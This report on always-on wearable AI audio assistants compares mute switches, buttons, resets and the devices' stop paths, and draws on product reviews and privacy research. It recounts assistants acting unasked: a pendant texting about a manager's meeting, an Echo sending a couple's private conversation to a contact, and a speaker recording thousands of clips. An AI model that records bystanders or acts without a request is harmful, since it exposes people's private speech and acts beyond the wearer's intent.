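# Off switches, overrides and resets for always-on wearable AI audio assistants

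## How always-on wearable assistants work and what goes wrong

An always-on wearable AI assistant is a pendant, clip, wristband, earpiece or pair of glasses that listens for much of the day and answers by voice or message. "Always-on" means the microphone captures sound by default, without needing a press or a wake word (a spoken trigger such as "Alexa") each time. A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses the captured speech to produce replies, summaries and reminders and, in some products, to carry out errands. The microphone can also pick up other people's voices, and most of these bystanders, unlike the wearer, did not choose to have the device around.

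Stopping such a device is harder than stopping an app. Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* notes that people close an app that glitches, but a wearable may have been on them all day before it starts leaking private data. A wearable also often has no window to close. Its working parts are spread across the body, a phone and a company's servers, and each control (a mute, a power button, a spoken "stop", a setting in the phone app, a deletion of stored memories) reaches only some of them.

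### The products

Friend, a pendant from a start-up run by Avi Schiffmann, is the clearest example. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) reported that the pendant, as announced, connects to an iPhone over Bluetooth and listens continually to what happens around the wearer. The wearer presses a button to address the assistant directly, but the microphone is live whether or not the button is pressed, and the assistant can send unprompted messages. Roytburg's two-week review for Fortune, *I tried the viral AI ‘Friend’ necklace everyone’s talking about* (2025), reported that the company had sold about 3,000 pendants and shipped 1,000 by October 2025.

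Friend relaunched its AI pendant on 30 July 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* that the price rose from $129 to $249. The main addition was a speaker. The earlier model could answer only in text, according to Wright (2026) in *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant*. Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* confirms that the new model keeps the always-on microphone.

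Bee is harder to classify. It began as a wristband from a small company that Amazon bought in 2025. *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (Rao, 2026) calls the first model, the Bee Pioneer, "always-listening". Bee's own instructions list a short press of the single button as "mute/unmute", which also implies that the device records until someone mutes it. In 2026, however, Amazon described the button as starting and stopping capture, with a green light while recording is on. Both descriptions fit a toggle, but they differ on whether the device records before anyone presses the button. The difference matters little for a wearer who turns recording on in the morning and leaves it on.

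Amazon announced two further models on 15 October 2026. CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* describes the Bee Frontier as a $74.99 silicone wristband that also clips to clothing, and the Bee Eclipse as a $99.99 device the size of a credit card that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. The Frontier went on sale immediately, but the Eclipse had no release date.

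The Limitless Pendant is built for work. It listens continuously and transcribes meetings, calls and conversations into searchable notes (Forristal, 2026, *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*). Meta bought the pendant's maker in December 2025. The same roundup covers Omi, an $89 device that listens constantly and passes conversations to ChatGPT.

Meta's Muse Charm is not always-on. According to MacRumors' *Meta Launches $299 Muse Charm* (2026), orders for the $299 device opened on 1 December 2026 for a launch on 3 December, and the wearer presses a side button to activate the assistant. This is close to push-to-talk, a design in which the microphone is off until the wearer presses a control. It removes one problem of always-on assistants but keeps most of the others. Meta shows the device taking live notes in a meeting, so a single press can start a long recording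 of everyone in the room.

### One sentence, from microphone to reply

Suppose a wearer tells a colleague over lunch, "I should send Priya the budget by Friday." Nobody has addressed the assistant. A chain of parts determines what happens to the sentence next, and a stop could work or fail at each one.

Wearable assistants usually have more than one microphone. Bee has two, which filter noise, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. Several microphones also allow beamforming, in which the device compares the sound arriving at each and favours one direction, typically the wearer's mouth. Software can then determine how much of a colleague's half of the conversation gets through. Meta's *Use device microphones and speakers*, a guide for developers who write apps for its glasses, says that when the glasses send audio over the Bluetooth mode meant for phone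 calls, beamforming isolates the wearer's voice and greatly reduces everyone else's. When they send audio together with video from the camera, they do not isolate the wearer's voice, and other voices and noise come through at their natural levels. A bystander could not tell from the microphones which of these is happening.

Accounts conflict on whether Bee records people other than the wearer. Its makers told Android Authority in 2025 that it records only the wearer, but Forristal's roundup describes it as recording everything it picks up. Bystanders would be wise to assume that it records them too.

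The device then holds the sound in a buffer, a small store, until it can be sent. In the simplest design the buffer covers only a moment's delay, but it can hold much more. Fieldy, which makes a wearable note-taker, says its device keeps recording when the Bluetooth connection drops and sends everything to the phone once it is back in range. On current firmware this feature is always active. It is convenient for someone whose phone is in a locker, but it also means that switching off the phone to cut off the device only postpones the upload.

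The sound normally goes from the buffer to a phone app by Bluetooth, and the app sends it over the internet to a server. Android Authority described Bee as working this way. The Muse Charm can bypass the phone because it has its own Wi-Fi and 5G connections, and Meta encourages buyers to leave the phone behind. Turning off the phone may have no effect on a device like this.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. In commercial products this usually happens on a server, although some open-source projects let owners run both the recognition and the language model on their own computers. Companies often describe what happens to the audio at this point as a privacy protection. Amazon says that Bee processes conversations in real time and never stores audio, and Bee's *Your personal wearable AI* adds that the audio is deleted immediately and that only the customer controls the encryption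 of what remains. After the recording of the lunch is gone, the sentence about Priya remains as text in the transcript, and perhaps in a summary, until the customer deletes it.

The language model receives the text, the session context and long-term memory. The session context is the recent conversation, which the model reads when it composes its next reply. Long-term memory consists of facts and summaries about the wearer that the system stores and reuses across conversations. Models good enough for open conversation generally need more computing power and energy than a pendant can supply, so this step also runs on a server. Memories can be stored elsewhere. In 2024, the plan for Friend was to keep its memories on the necklace and upload nothing.

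Without a wake word, the system also has to infer whether a sentence was meant for it. A smart speaker can use the word "Alexa" as a rough signal, but an always-on pendant has to guess from the content, and in a noisy room it has only fragments of that content. Wrong guesses cause much of the misbehaviour described below.

Finally, the assistant produces an output, which may be a spoken reply through the device's speaker, a notification on the phone, or a background task that continues on a server after the conversation has ended. Bee's Actions feature connects to the wearer's email and calendar, and can draft an email if the wearer mentions needing to send one. It is designed to pick up sentences like the remark about the budget. Meta advertises the Muse Charm as doing research, tracking prices and sorting out schedules while its owner is at lunch. Because such tasks run on a server, they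 can continue after a stop that acts only on the device.

All of this takes time. Roytburg usually waited seven to ten seconds for Friend to answer. If a wearer mutes the microphone three seconds after speaking, the sentence is already on its way through the phone and the server. The stop path is the chain of parts that a stop signal passes through before the behaviour ends. If it goes no further than the microphone, the reply will still arrive.

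### Four kinds of misbehaviour

It helps to sort the faults by what the wearer would want to stop.

Unwanted capture is recording that the wearer did not intend or that a bystander had no reason to expect. On devices with a wake word, it is typically a false activation, in which the assistant starts recording or responding when nobody addressed it. Unwanted capture is harder to define on an always-on device, which records unaddressed speech by design. Recording while muted, or when the wearer believes the device is off, is clearly a fault. Normal operation around people who have not chosen to talk to the device is a less clear case. During Roytburg's review, for example, the pendant worked as sold when it picked up a meeting with her manager and a friend's account of trouble at work.

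Unwanted speech or messages are outputs that nobody requested. The best documented case on a wearable comes from the same two conversations. During the meeting, Friend sent Roytburg a text that began "Whoa, your manager approves me?" and asked what had prompted the endorsement. While a friend of hers was talking about a job, the pendant texted Roytburg to ask how she dealt with the manager and the vice-president in the story. When she was quiet for a while, it sent messages asking whether everything was all right. Roytburg attributed the interruptions to the pendant's inability to tell background chatter from speech meant for it.

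Roytburg tested one pendant for two weeks, and Schiffmann told her the company was working on its faults, so her review can't establish how often Friend interrupts people today. The relaunch does make interruptions harder to ignore. Roytburg's pendant could only send texts, which she could leave unread until the meeting was over, but a pendant with a speaker could make the same mistake out loud in front of the manager.

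Wrong actions are those the wearer did not ask for, such as sending a message to the wrong person, scheduling a meeting nobody wanted, or making a purchase. In the best-known example, from May 2018, an Amazon Echo smart speaker in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. According to Amazon, the speaker misheard a background word as "Alexa" and later speech as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who the message was for, matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list, asked for confirmation, and misheard something else as "right". Both spoken checks failed because the couple did not notice the questions and the device accepted background talk as the answers.

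No equally well documented case seems to exist for an always-on wearable. This is weak reassurance, because the first generation of pendants mostly took notes and sent texts, and links to email and calendars are recent. A device that picks up half-sentences all day also has far more speech to misinterpret than a speaker on a kitchen counter.

Corrupted state is a fault in the system's stored data that keeps the system malfunctioning after the conversation that caused the fault ends. About a week and a half into the review, Friend lost Roytburg's name and produced repeated apologies for having called her Eva.

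Friend also responded unreliably to speech. Roytburg often had to press her lips to the pendant and repeat herself two or three times to get a coherent reply. Sometimes she got no reply, and at other times the device disconnected. The same problem could affect any spoken control, so a wearer should not count on the pendant picking up "stop".

### How often devices activate by mistake

Researchers have carefully counted false activations in smart speakers, though the main counts are now old. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of audio from 12 television shows, twice, near popular smart speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom, and recorded each time a speaker activated without its wake word. The highest rate was 0.95 false activations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words spoken. Most were short, but on some devices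 a tenth lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch a sentence or two.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) played television, news and other recordings to 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers. They also used a pronouncing dictionary to search for words that sound like each wake word. They found hundreds of accidental triggers. Many false activations come from words that predictably sound like the wake word, and manufacturers can look for these before selling a device.

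The hourly and per-word rates of false activation from Dubois and colleagues together imply about 6,600 words an hour, which is dense television dialogue. Someone who wore a wake-word device through 16 waking hours of that would get about 15 false activations. Someone who heard 20,000 words in a day would get about three. These numbers give a rough sense of scale rather than a forecast, because both start from the high end of what the researchers observed on hardware that is now more than six years old, and recognition has improved since.

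The scale of the problem on always-on pendants is unknown, since no comparable 2025 or 2026 measurement on a wearable appears to have been published. The method used for speakers would need changes, because these pendants have no wake word to mishear and so no activations to count. The closest equivalent would be to count unrequested messages or spoken remarks per hour of other people's conversation, and to measure the share of bystander speech that ends up in the transcript. Roytburg's review shows that one pendant produced at least one unrequested message or remark in 2025, but there is little other public evidence.

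### Which control ends which fault

Most people would choose the mute control. Even the strongest kind, a hardware mute that electrically cuts the microphone's power or signal, only stops audio capture, the first step of the chain. It does not stop a reply already on its way or an email the assistant is drafting on a server, and it does not correct a wrong fact in long-term memory.

Switching the whole device off also silences the speaker, but phone app notifications and server tasks can continue, and the stored errors will still be there when the device comes back on. A factory reset returns the device to its original settings and erases what is stored on it, but it may leave memories untouched if they belong to an online account, and it cannot recall a message that has already been sent. Deleting the account's memory can fix corrupted state, but it does not stop the microphone from recording.

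So the right control depends on the fault, and a wearer facing two faults at once may need two controls.

| Misbehaviour | Control that could end it | What that control can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted capture | Mute at the microphone, or power off | Replies in progress, server tasks, transcripts already made |
| Unwanted speech or messages | A stop command or button for the current reply; a setting that limits unprompted messages | The microphone, server tasks, stored memory |
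| Wrong actions | Cancelling the task on the server; disconnecting email, calendar or payment accounts | The microphone, other tasks, anything already sent or bought |
| Corrupted state | Clearing the session context, or correcting or deleting long-term memory | The microphone, and tasks that began from the faulty information |

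## Cutting off the microphone

A mute button can work through hardware or software. A hardware mute breaks the microphone's circuit, so software can't undo it. A software mute changes a setting so that a program discards sound while the microphone stays powered, and anyone who controls the program can reverse it. Both kinds may turn on the same red light, so a wearer can't tell which one a device has by pressing the button.

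### Where the sound can stop

The microphone in a small device is usually a chip a few millimetres across. A membrane inside it moves with the sound, and a converter turns the movement into a stream of bits. The converter needs power and a clock, a steady electrical pulse that sets the pace of the bits. It sends the bits to the processor along a data line. A designer can interrupt the power, the clock or the data line. Without power or a clock, the microphone produces nothing. If only the data line is broken, the microphone keeps converting sound, but the bits never reach the processor.

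Disconnecting a microphone counts as a hardware mute only if software can't reconnect it. When the wearer slides a metal contact out of the power line, nobody can close the gap remotely. If the processor controls an electronic switch on that line instead, the microphone still loses power, but new software could restore it. Stopping the microphone's clock signal has the same weakness, because the processor usually generates the signal and can restart it at any time.

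Further along, the firmware (the device's built-in software) can discard the sound, the phone app can stop forwarding it, or the server can delete it on arrival. These cuts need no extra parts, and a wearer can often make them from a phone. But the later the cut comes, the further the wearer's speech has travelled. A cut at the phone may only delay the upload, as with Fieldy's note-taker.

| Where the sound stops | Who could undo the cut remotely | What still works |
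|---|---|---|
| Microphone power, through a mechanical switch | Nobody | Speaker, wireless connection, sound already stored |
| Clock or data line, through a mechanical switch | Nobody | The same; the microphone may also stay powered |
| Power, clock or data, through a part that the processor controls | The maker, with an update; an attacker who takes over the device | Speaker, wireless connection, sound already stored |
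| Firmware | The maker, with an update; an attacker who takes over the device | The microphone and everything else on the device |
| Phone app | The maker, with an update; anyone who controls the phone | The microphone and the device's own storage |
| Server | The company; anyone who breaks into its systems | Recording and uploading |

### Home Assistant Voice PE

Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, or Voice PE, is a good worked example because anyone can inspect its design. It is a $59 voice assistant for the home, not a wearable, and it works with Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation system. Home Assistant's *The era of open voice assistants has arrived* (2024) introduced the device and claims that its mute switch physically cuts power to the microphone. The *Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition Datasheet V1.1*, from Nabu Casa, the company behind the device, makes the same claim.

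The circuit diagram from Home Assistant (2024) shows two digital microphones, each with pins for power, clock and data, and a part marked "Mute Switch". It also shows a voltage regulator marked "MIC Power" and a buffer, a chip that can pass or block a signal, marked "MIC Data Ctrl". The labels suggest that the switch both cuts the microphones' power and blocks their data. Two other lines appear to carry the switch's position to the device's two processors, which would let the software detect the mute without controlling it.

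Voice PE also has a software mute toggle in its settings. Nabu Casa says the toggle does not work while the physical switch is set to mute, so nobody can unmute the device from the settings page. By itself, this lockout is weak evidence that the switch cuts off the microphone in hardware, because a programmer could easily write software that ignores the toggle while the switch is set to mute.

The published design is better evidence. Home Assistant had released the editable circuit and board layout files by the time its *Next iteration of our Voice Assistant is here* (2025) appeared. The firmware is also open, and ordinary screws hold the case together. A sceptical owner can slide the switch and check with a voltmeter whether the microphones still have power. Few owners will do this, but anyone who finds that the microphones are still powered can warn the others.

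Since the switch acts only on the microphones, the speaker, the Wi-Fi and the volume dial should keep working.

### The switches on Echo and Google speakers

According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, pressing the microphone button on an Echo speaker disconnects power to the microphones and turns on a red light. Amazon (2023) adds that the circuit can power the red light or the microphones, but never both at once. If that is right, an attacker who took over the software could not show a red light while the microphones were live.

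An independent teardown supports Amazon's account for one model. A hardware blogger called Electronupdate took apart an Echo Flex, a small Echo that plugs into a wall socket, and opened the chips to identify them. Hackaday's *Is Your Echo Flex Listening* (2021) reports that they contained a Schmitt trigger, which cleans up the electrical noise of a button press; a flip-flop, which stores a single bit; and a NAND gate, a basic logic element. Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021) reports the conclusion that the microphones have no power when the button glows red.

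A few simple chips, rather than Amazon's software, appear to keep the microphones muted. Neither Hackaday nor Wearable Reviews reports whether the main processor can also change the flip-flop, which would let software unmute the microphones. A flip-flop also loses its setting when the power goes off, whereas a slide switch stays where the owner left it. One Hackaday reader suggested rewiring the Flex to start up muted, which implies that it normally starts with the microphones on. Another wondered whether a digital microphone could draw enough power through its clock pin to keep working. Nobody showed that it could, but also blocking the data line, as Voice PE seems to do, would address that risk.

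Two other teardowns are weaker evidence because neither traces the circuit. *Echo Dot 3rd Gen Smart Speaker Teardown* identifies a flip-flop that "appears to" switch the microphones, and *Amazon Echo Flex Teardown* finds the same part next to a microphone. Both infer the part's function from its presence.

People can still speak to Alexa even when an Echo's own microphones are completely disconnected. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off* explains that a muted Echo still accepts voice commands through the Alexa phone app and the Alexa Voice Remote.

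Google's speakers also have to be muted by hand. Google's *Learn about the lights on your speaker* tells owners to slide a physical switch, or press a button on the original Google Home, but does not explain what the switch disconnects. iFixit's *Google Nest Audio Teardown* shows the mute switch on a separate small circuit board, connected to the rest of the speaker by a flexible cable. This layout is equally consistent with a switch that cuts power to the microphones and one that only signals the processor to stop listening. A physical switch therefore does not guarantee a hardware mute, and the public evidence for one is weaker for Google's speakers than for Amazon's.

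### Whether any wearable has a hardware mute

It is unclear whether any wearable on sale has a true hardware mute. In *Turn Your Echo Frames (2nd Generation) Microphones On or Off*, Amazon tells wearers of its smart glasses to press the action button twice, which turns off both the microphones and phone notifications and makes a light flash red. Amazon claims that muting an Echo speaker cuts power to its microphones, but it does not claim this for the glasses in those instructions.

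Something inside the glasses has to distinguish a double press from a single one, and in most small devices the processor does this. Turning off phone notifications is almost certainly done in software too. If software interprets the button, it probably also controls whether the microphones are on, even if they lose power as a result. The same doubt applies to Bee's mute button. Either product could still have a hardware mute, but it is safer to assume a software mute until the maker publishes the circuit design or someone traces the circuit.

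### Candid Mic

People may also distrust a hardware mute that they can't see. *Powering for Privacy* (Do, Arora and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews with ten people who avoided smart speakers because of privacy concerns. Several doubted mute buttons, and one said that only a visible gap in the circuit would give them more confidence.

Some owners already unplug their speakers for this reason. *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018) presents two prototypes for people who want a cut-off outside the speaker, one that cuts its power and one that jams its microphones. Unplugging a speaker assures people that its microphones are off, but the speaker has to restart afterwards, and a battery-powered pendant can't be unplugged. A wearer or bystander could carry a jammer, but Do and colleagues note that it may still let some speech through, depending on the type of microphone and the direction of the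 jamming sound.

Do and colleagues wanted to give users the certainty of unplugging a device without the wait. They showed interviewees mock-ups of three microphones that would run only on energy from a deliberate action: touching a plate that turns body heat into electricity, rubbing a surface, or opening a cover to let in light. Interviewees worried that a coffee cup might turn on the touch version and that rubbing took too much effort. The researchers built the version with a cover and named it Candid Mic.

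Candid Mic is a small hinged case. The user presses a lever to open the spring-loaded lid and closes it by hand. The lid holds the microphone and its radio circuit. The device has no battery. Photodiodes in the base power it by turning light into electricity. The wires between the base and the lid run through the hinge, in plain view, and touch only when the case is open. Closing the lid therefore cuts the power both by separating the wires and by leaving the photodiodes in the dark.

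Five photodiodes power the microphone circuit, each supplying about 250 nanowatts in ordinary light. That is far too little for Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so the circuit uses backscatter, a technique that alters and reflects radio waves from a nearby transmitter. Sound changes the microphone's capacitance (its ability to store charge), which shifts the frequency of an oscillator. The circuit uses the oscillator to alter the waves it reflects, and a receiver turns the reflections back into sound.

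Two more photodiodes power the indicator, a polymer patch that is magenta without power. At 0.45 volts, the patch turns clear and reveals green paper underneath. When the lid closes, a conductive sheet drains the patch's charge and it turns magenta again. The indicator and the microphone run on separate photodiodes, so green shows only that the case is open and in the light, not that the microphone is working.

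For the main test, Do and colleagues recruited 16 people with privacy concerns about smart speakers. Each participant used both Candid Mic and an Amazon Echo Dot, and the researchers varied the order. Participants watched a video about each device, asked it about the weather, and tried muting and unmuting it. Then they rated how confident they were that the muted microphone could not capture their speech. Fourteen rated Candid Mic higher than the Echo Dot, one rated them equal, and one rated Candid Mic lower. The median ratings were 5 for Candid Mic and 2.5 for the Echo Dot, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

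Participants were slightly less confident that Candid Mic would pick up their speech when they wanted it to. Ten rated the two devices equally on this and six rated Candid Mic lower. The median rating was 4.5 for Candid Mic and 5 for the other device.

When explaining their ratings, many participants, including some who said they knew little about electronics, cited the visible break in the power line. But the comparison favoured Candid Mic, because its cut-off was visible and the researchers did not tell participants that the Echo Dot has an internal one. The sample also included an unusually large share of people with a background in computer science.

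Participants did not use a working Candid Mic. The real prototype needed steady light and a precise position relative to its antenna, so the researchers simulated it. One of them watched the lid from behind a one-way mirror. A hidden microphone recorded the participant's commands, and the researcher played them to the Alexa app when the lid was open. A concealed coin battery powered the indicator. One participant remarked that the disconnected wires could be a deception, which was correct in this study because the hidden microphone was recording.

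The study is good evidence that people trust a gap they can see, at least for an hour in a laboratory. It provides little evidence about whether Candid Mic would work in daily life. Participants worried that it would break if someone knocked it off a table, or that the exposed contacts would rust in a damp room. If someone wore it, sweat would make the rust worse and a coat would block the light. An always-on pendant of this kind would also have to hang open all day.

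### Three principles for physical privacy

*Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (Do, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Candid Mic alongside two other prototypes from the same line of research. One is a film over a laptop's webcam that stays opaque until the user presses a button to send current through it, and turns opaque again automatically when the camera's light goes off. The other is an RFID tag, the kind of chip in contactless cards, with a gap in its antenna. Pressing the tag pushes red conductive liquid into the gap, which makes the tag readable. When the user lets go, trapped air pushes the liquid back.

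The researchers draw three design principles from these prototypes:

- **Direct physical manipulation.** The user turns the sensor on or off through a physical action with an obvious effect, such as covering a lens.
- **Perceptible assurance.** The user can perceive whether the sensor is able to capture anything, and the sign of this is physically tied to the sensor, so that the two can't disagree.
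- **Intent-aligned activation and deactivation.** Only a deliberate action turns the sensor on, and it turns off automatically when the user has finished.

Candid Mic only partly meets the last principle, because it stays on until someone remembers to close it. An always-on assistant conflicts with that principle by design. A maker could still apply the other two principles to the mute control, for example with a sliding cover that visibly separates two electrical contacts.

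The evidence for these principles comes from small studies of trust, with 20 participants for the webcam cover and 17 for the tag. Participants trusted the prototypes more than the ordinary alternatives. But people can trust a device too little or too much. If Amazon's account of the Echo is accurate, a muted Echo Dot also cuts all power to its microphones, yet its trust rating was half of Candid Mic's. Do and colleagues also warn of "privacy theater", in which a dishonest manufacturer could hide a capacitor in a device like Candid Mic to keep the microphone running after the wires had visibly separated. A visible gap helps most when an outsider can also check what else is in the case.

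### Capturing only the wearer's voice

Some designers try to protect bystanders without turning the microphone off altogether. Bild's *MeMic only has ears for you* describes a wearable prototype from the MIT Media Lab that activates its microphone only when the wearer is speaking, so it doesn't record other people's conversations while the wearer is silent. Someone who talks over the wearer could still be recorded.

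The Taya Necklace, an $89 note-taking pendant, stays off until the wearer taps it, and a second tap stops the recording, according to the wearable-technology publication Wareable. Its directional microphones favour the wearer's voice, and a speaker-verification system compares the audio with a voice sample from setup.

The tap probably protects bystanders more than the filtering does. Directional microphones weaken sound from other directions but don't eliminate it, and software has to receive a voice before it can reject it. So while the necklace is recording, a bystander's privacy depends on how well the software works and whether a later update changes it. Wareable was unsure whether the isolation would work in a noisy place.

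Wearer-only capture would have prevented the messages that Friend sent Roytburg in response to other people's speech. But it would still record the lunchtime remark about Priya's budget, because the wearer said it. It also gives the wearer no way to stop being recorded, so it can't replace a mute.

### What a hardware mute costs

The space a switch and its extra chips take up is probably their smallest drawback. Voice PE is 84 millimetres square, so it has plenty of room for them. A pendant is much smaller and has to hold a battery, but the parts are tiny.

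Water is harder to deal with. Nabu Casa specifies Voice PE for dry indoor use only, whereas a wearable is exposed to rain and sweat every week. A sliding switch usually needs an opening in the case, and each opening needs a seal that can wear out. A known alternative is to use a magnet on the outside to operate a metal contact inside a sealed case, but this takes up more room, and a strong magnet nearby could trip it by accident. Makers already have to protect the microphone's sound hole from water, so a hardware mute adds to an existing problem.

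Losing functions matters more to the wearer. With the microphone off, the wearer can't use their voice to unmute the assistant, interrupt it or call for help through it. Someone whose hands are full, or who finds small switches hard to operate, may have bought the device to avoid using their hands. Phone calls and noise cancellation on earpieces may depend on the same microphones. A maker could give the assistant its own microphone, but that would take more space and leave a live microphone on a supposedly muted device.

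A hardware mute also doesn't erase the last few seconds of speech, which may still be in the buffer. Combining the two kinds of mute could fix this: when the switch moves, a signal like the one on Voice PE's mute-detection lines would prompt the firmware to erase the buffer and cancel the upload. The wearer would have to trust the firmware with those last few seconds, but not with anything said afterwards.

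For everyday faults, such as a pendant that keeps commenting on a meeting, a working software mute is enough, and it is cheaper and easier to reverse than a hardware one. A hardware mute is worth the extra expense and inconvenience when the wearer distrusts the software, because of a bug, an attacker or the company's incentives. A lawyer meeting a client has a much stronger reason to want one than someone who is tired of being interrupted.

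A microphone switch covers only the device it is on. The wearer's phone has microphones too, and a companion app with permission to use them could let the same assistant listen through the phone. A watch, a laptop or someone else's pendant may also be in range. A wearer who needs a conversation to stay private can check the app's microphone permission as well as the switch, or leave the wearable and the phone in another room.

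## Buttons and touch controls on the body

Pendants and clips often have a single button for starting recordings, asking questions, pairing with a phone and resetting the device. How easily a wearer can stop the assistant by hand depends on which command the maker assigns to the easiest press.

### One button, many commands

A button can only be up or down, so the firmware tells commands apart by timing. If the button stays down past a set limit, the firmware registers a hold. If the wearer lets go sooner, the firmware waits a fraction of a second for another press before it registers a single press. It also has to ignore the few milliseconds in which the metal contacts bounce against each other, or one press would count as several.

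If a device allows 0.4 seconds for the second press of a double press, a single press usually takes effect 0.4 seconds late, and two presses half a second apart register as two single presses. A longer window helps people who press more slowly but delays single presses further.

Software determines what each button press does, so a maker can change a button's function without changing the hardware. Bee lets wearers reassign the double press in its app. The Limitless Pendant also works with the app from Omi, another maker of wearables, but according to Omi's *FAQ*, the pendant's button does not perform actions there yet. The button sequence for a factory reset still works, but the wearer has to use the phone to stop a recording. Force-closing the app stops it because the pendant, when used with Omi's app, streams sound live and stores none.

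The patterns below come from the makers' instructions for four devices. Bee's guide covers the Pioneer, and Liou's *Pendant Quick-Start Guide* and *How do I factory reset my Pendant?* cover the Limitless Pendant. Pocket's *Learn about the status light* covers a note-taking recorder. Amazon's microphone instructions and *Reset Your Echo Frames (2nd Generation)* cover the second-generation Echo Frames.

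| Device | One press | Two presses | Hold | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee Pioneer | Starts or stops recording | Processes the current conversation | Asks a question | Five rapid presses |
| Limitless Pendant | Stars a moment to find later | — | Two seconds: on or off | A tap, then an immediate hold until a purple light comes and goes |
| Pocket | Starts recording | Shows the battery level | Five seconds: on or off | Three presses, then a hold while the light blinks red |
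| Echo Frames (2nd generation) | Completes a restart | Turns microphones and phone notifications off or on | Begins a restart | Both volume buttons for 60 seconds |

Habits learned on one device can lead to mistakes on another. Someone used to Bee might give a Limitless Pendant one quick press to stop recording. The pendant would instead mark the conversation as important and keep recording.

### When one pattern turns into another

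Holding a button can also have several effects on a single device. On the Limitless Pendant, a hold can switch the device on or off, reset it, or take it into or out of recovery mode, depending on the timing and on what came before. To reset the pendant, the wearer taps the button and then immediately holds it. If the gap is too long, a solid red light comes on instead. According to Liou's *What do the different Pendant LED / light colors mean?*, solid red means recovery mode, which the wearer exits by holding the same button until the light goes off.

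The timing has also changed. Liou's *Pendant Troubleshooting*, which gives the earlier instructions, told wearers to let go when the white light disappeared, after about eight seconds, and then wait for purple. In the later instructions, wearers keep holding until the purple light has disappeared. A wearer who remembers the old sequence may let go too soon.

On Bee, a double press that is too slow probably counts as two single presses. If so, recording switches off and on again, or on and off, and the conversation is not processed. If the button registers only one of the presses, recording switches on or off. Zebra's *Operating the Device* describes a similar problem on a workplace voice badge, where one press puts a call on hold and two end it. A user whose second press fails may walk away from a call that is still open.

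People who think a press has failed tend to press again, faster. On Bee, five rapid presses trigger the reset or re-pairing sequence, so an impatient wearer could set it off while trying to stop a recording. Ray-Ban Meta glasses also use five presses, but Meta's *How to factory reset AI glasses and charging case* requires the wearer to fold both arms of the glasses first, which is impossible while wearing them, and to finish with a hold. To reset the Echo Frames, the wearer holds two buttons for a full minute, which is also hard to do by accident.

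### Why stopping needs the simplest press

A wearer is likely to need the stop command in the middle of something else, such as a meeting or a conversation in the street, and may not be able to look at the device. One short press is the easiest pattern to get right under those conditions. It works best if it only stops things, because the wearer can then repeat it without doing harm. On Bee, the same press starts and stops recording, so a wearer who wrongly thinks the device is recording will start a recording while trying to stop one. Recolx's *How to Record Audio* describes a half-second hold that also does both.

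According to Home Assistant's *Stopping the current process*, pressing the centre button on the Voice PE home assistant stops whatever is under way, whether a timer, a response, music or listening. Users can also say "stop", but only to end a timer or a response.

Amazon gives similar advice to manufacturers who build Alexa into their products. In its *AVS UX for Product Buttons*, a single press of the Action button interrupts speech or music, and must silence an alarm even without an internet connection. Amazon also strongly recommends giving that button no other functions. But a press during speech or music also makes Alexa listen for a new request, and if nobody speaks, playback resumes at its previous volume. This suits a cook who wants to change the song, but someone trying to silence a pendant in a meeting would get only a few seconds of quiet, while the device listened for a request.

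The easiest press to make on purpose is also the easiest to make by accident. For most wearers, an accidental stop does less harm than an accidental start, because it loses part of a set of notes, whereas an accidental start can record people who had reason to think the device was off. A maker could use a short press to stop recording and a longer one to start it, but none of the four devices in the table does this. An accidental stop matters more to someone who relies on the device as a memory aid, because a pendant that stops unnoticed at nine in the morning may miss the whole day.

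### Buttons, switches, touch surfaces and squeeze sensors

The type of control matters as well as the pattern. A touch surface usually has no moving parts and detects the change in an electric field when a finger comes near. A squeeze sensor, like the one in the stem of Apple's AirPods Pro, responds to pressure on the case. The comparison below is inferred from how the parts work, and wearer trials could change some entries.

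| Control | Finding it by feel | Accidental operation | Wear and water | Does its position show the state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical button | Easy if it is raised or has a rim; the click confirms the press | A bag strap or a hug can press it | The spring and seal wear out | No, it springs back |
| Slide switch | Easy, and a thumb can feel which way it is set | Less likely, though clothing can catch it | Sweat and grit can get into the slot | Yes |
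| Touch surface | Hard without a ridge or dimple, and there is no click | Likely: skin, hair and water can all register | Easy to seal, but unreliable when wet | No |
| Squeeze sensor | Fairly easy, because the wearer grips a whole part of the case | Adjusting the device can trigger it | Easy to seal, but its sensitivity can drift | No |

Most Google speakers have both a sliding microphone switch, which shows orange when the microphone is off, and a touch area for pausing music and stopping alarms, according to Google's guide to controlling devices by touch. On the Home Max, neither a spoken command nor the phone app can change the microphone setting.

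The same division would suit a pendant. A wearer could check a slide switch with a thumb under a coat, without looking at it or changing its setting. The "on" position doesn't guarantee that the microphone is live if software can also mute it, as on Voice PE, but a wearer who wants privacy mostly needs to be sure about "off".

### The Google Home Mini

A touch surface can also register touches that nobody made. On Google's Home Mini speaker, holding a finger on top started the assistant without the wake phrase, and a tap paused music or stopped an alarm. In 2017, when the Mini was new, false touches made it record almost constantly.

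Artem Russakovskii of the technology site Android Police received a Mini at Google's launch event on 4 October and put it in his bathroom. Zeus News carries his day-by-day account. Two days later he turned on a television nearby, and the speaker began switching itself on several times a minute, usually to reply that it did not understand. Even a knock on the wall could set it off. It also moved the music playing in his office to the bathroom. In his Google account he found thousands of recordings, dating back to the day he set the speaker up. The only outward sign of the recording had been four flashing lights on the speaker, which he wasn't looking at.

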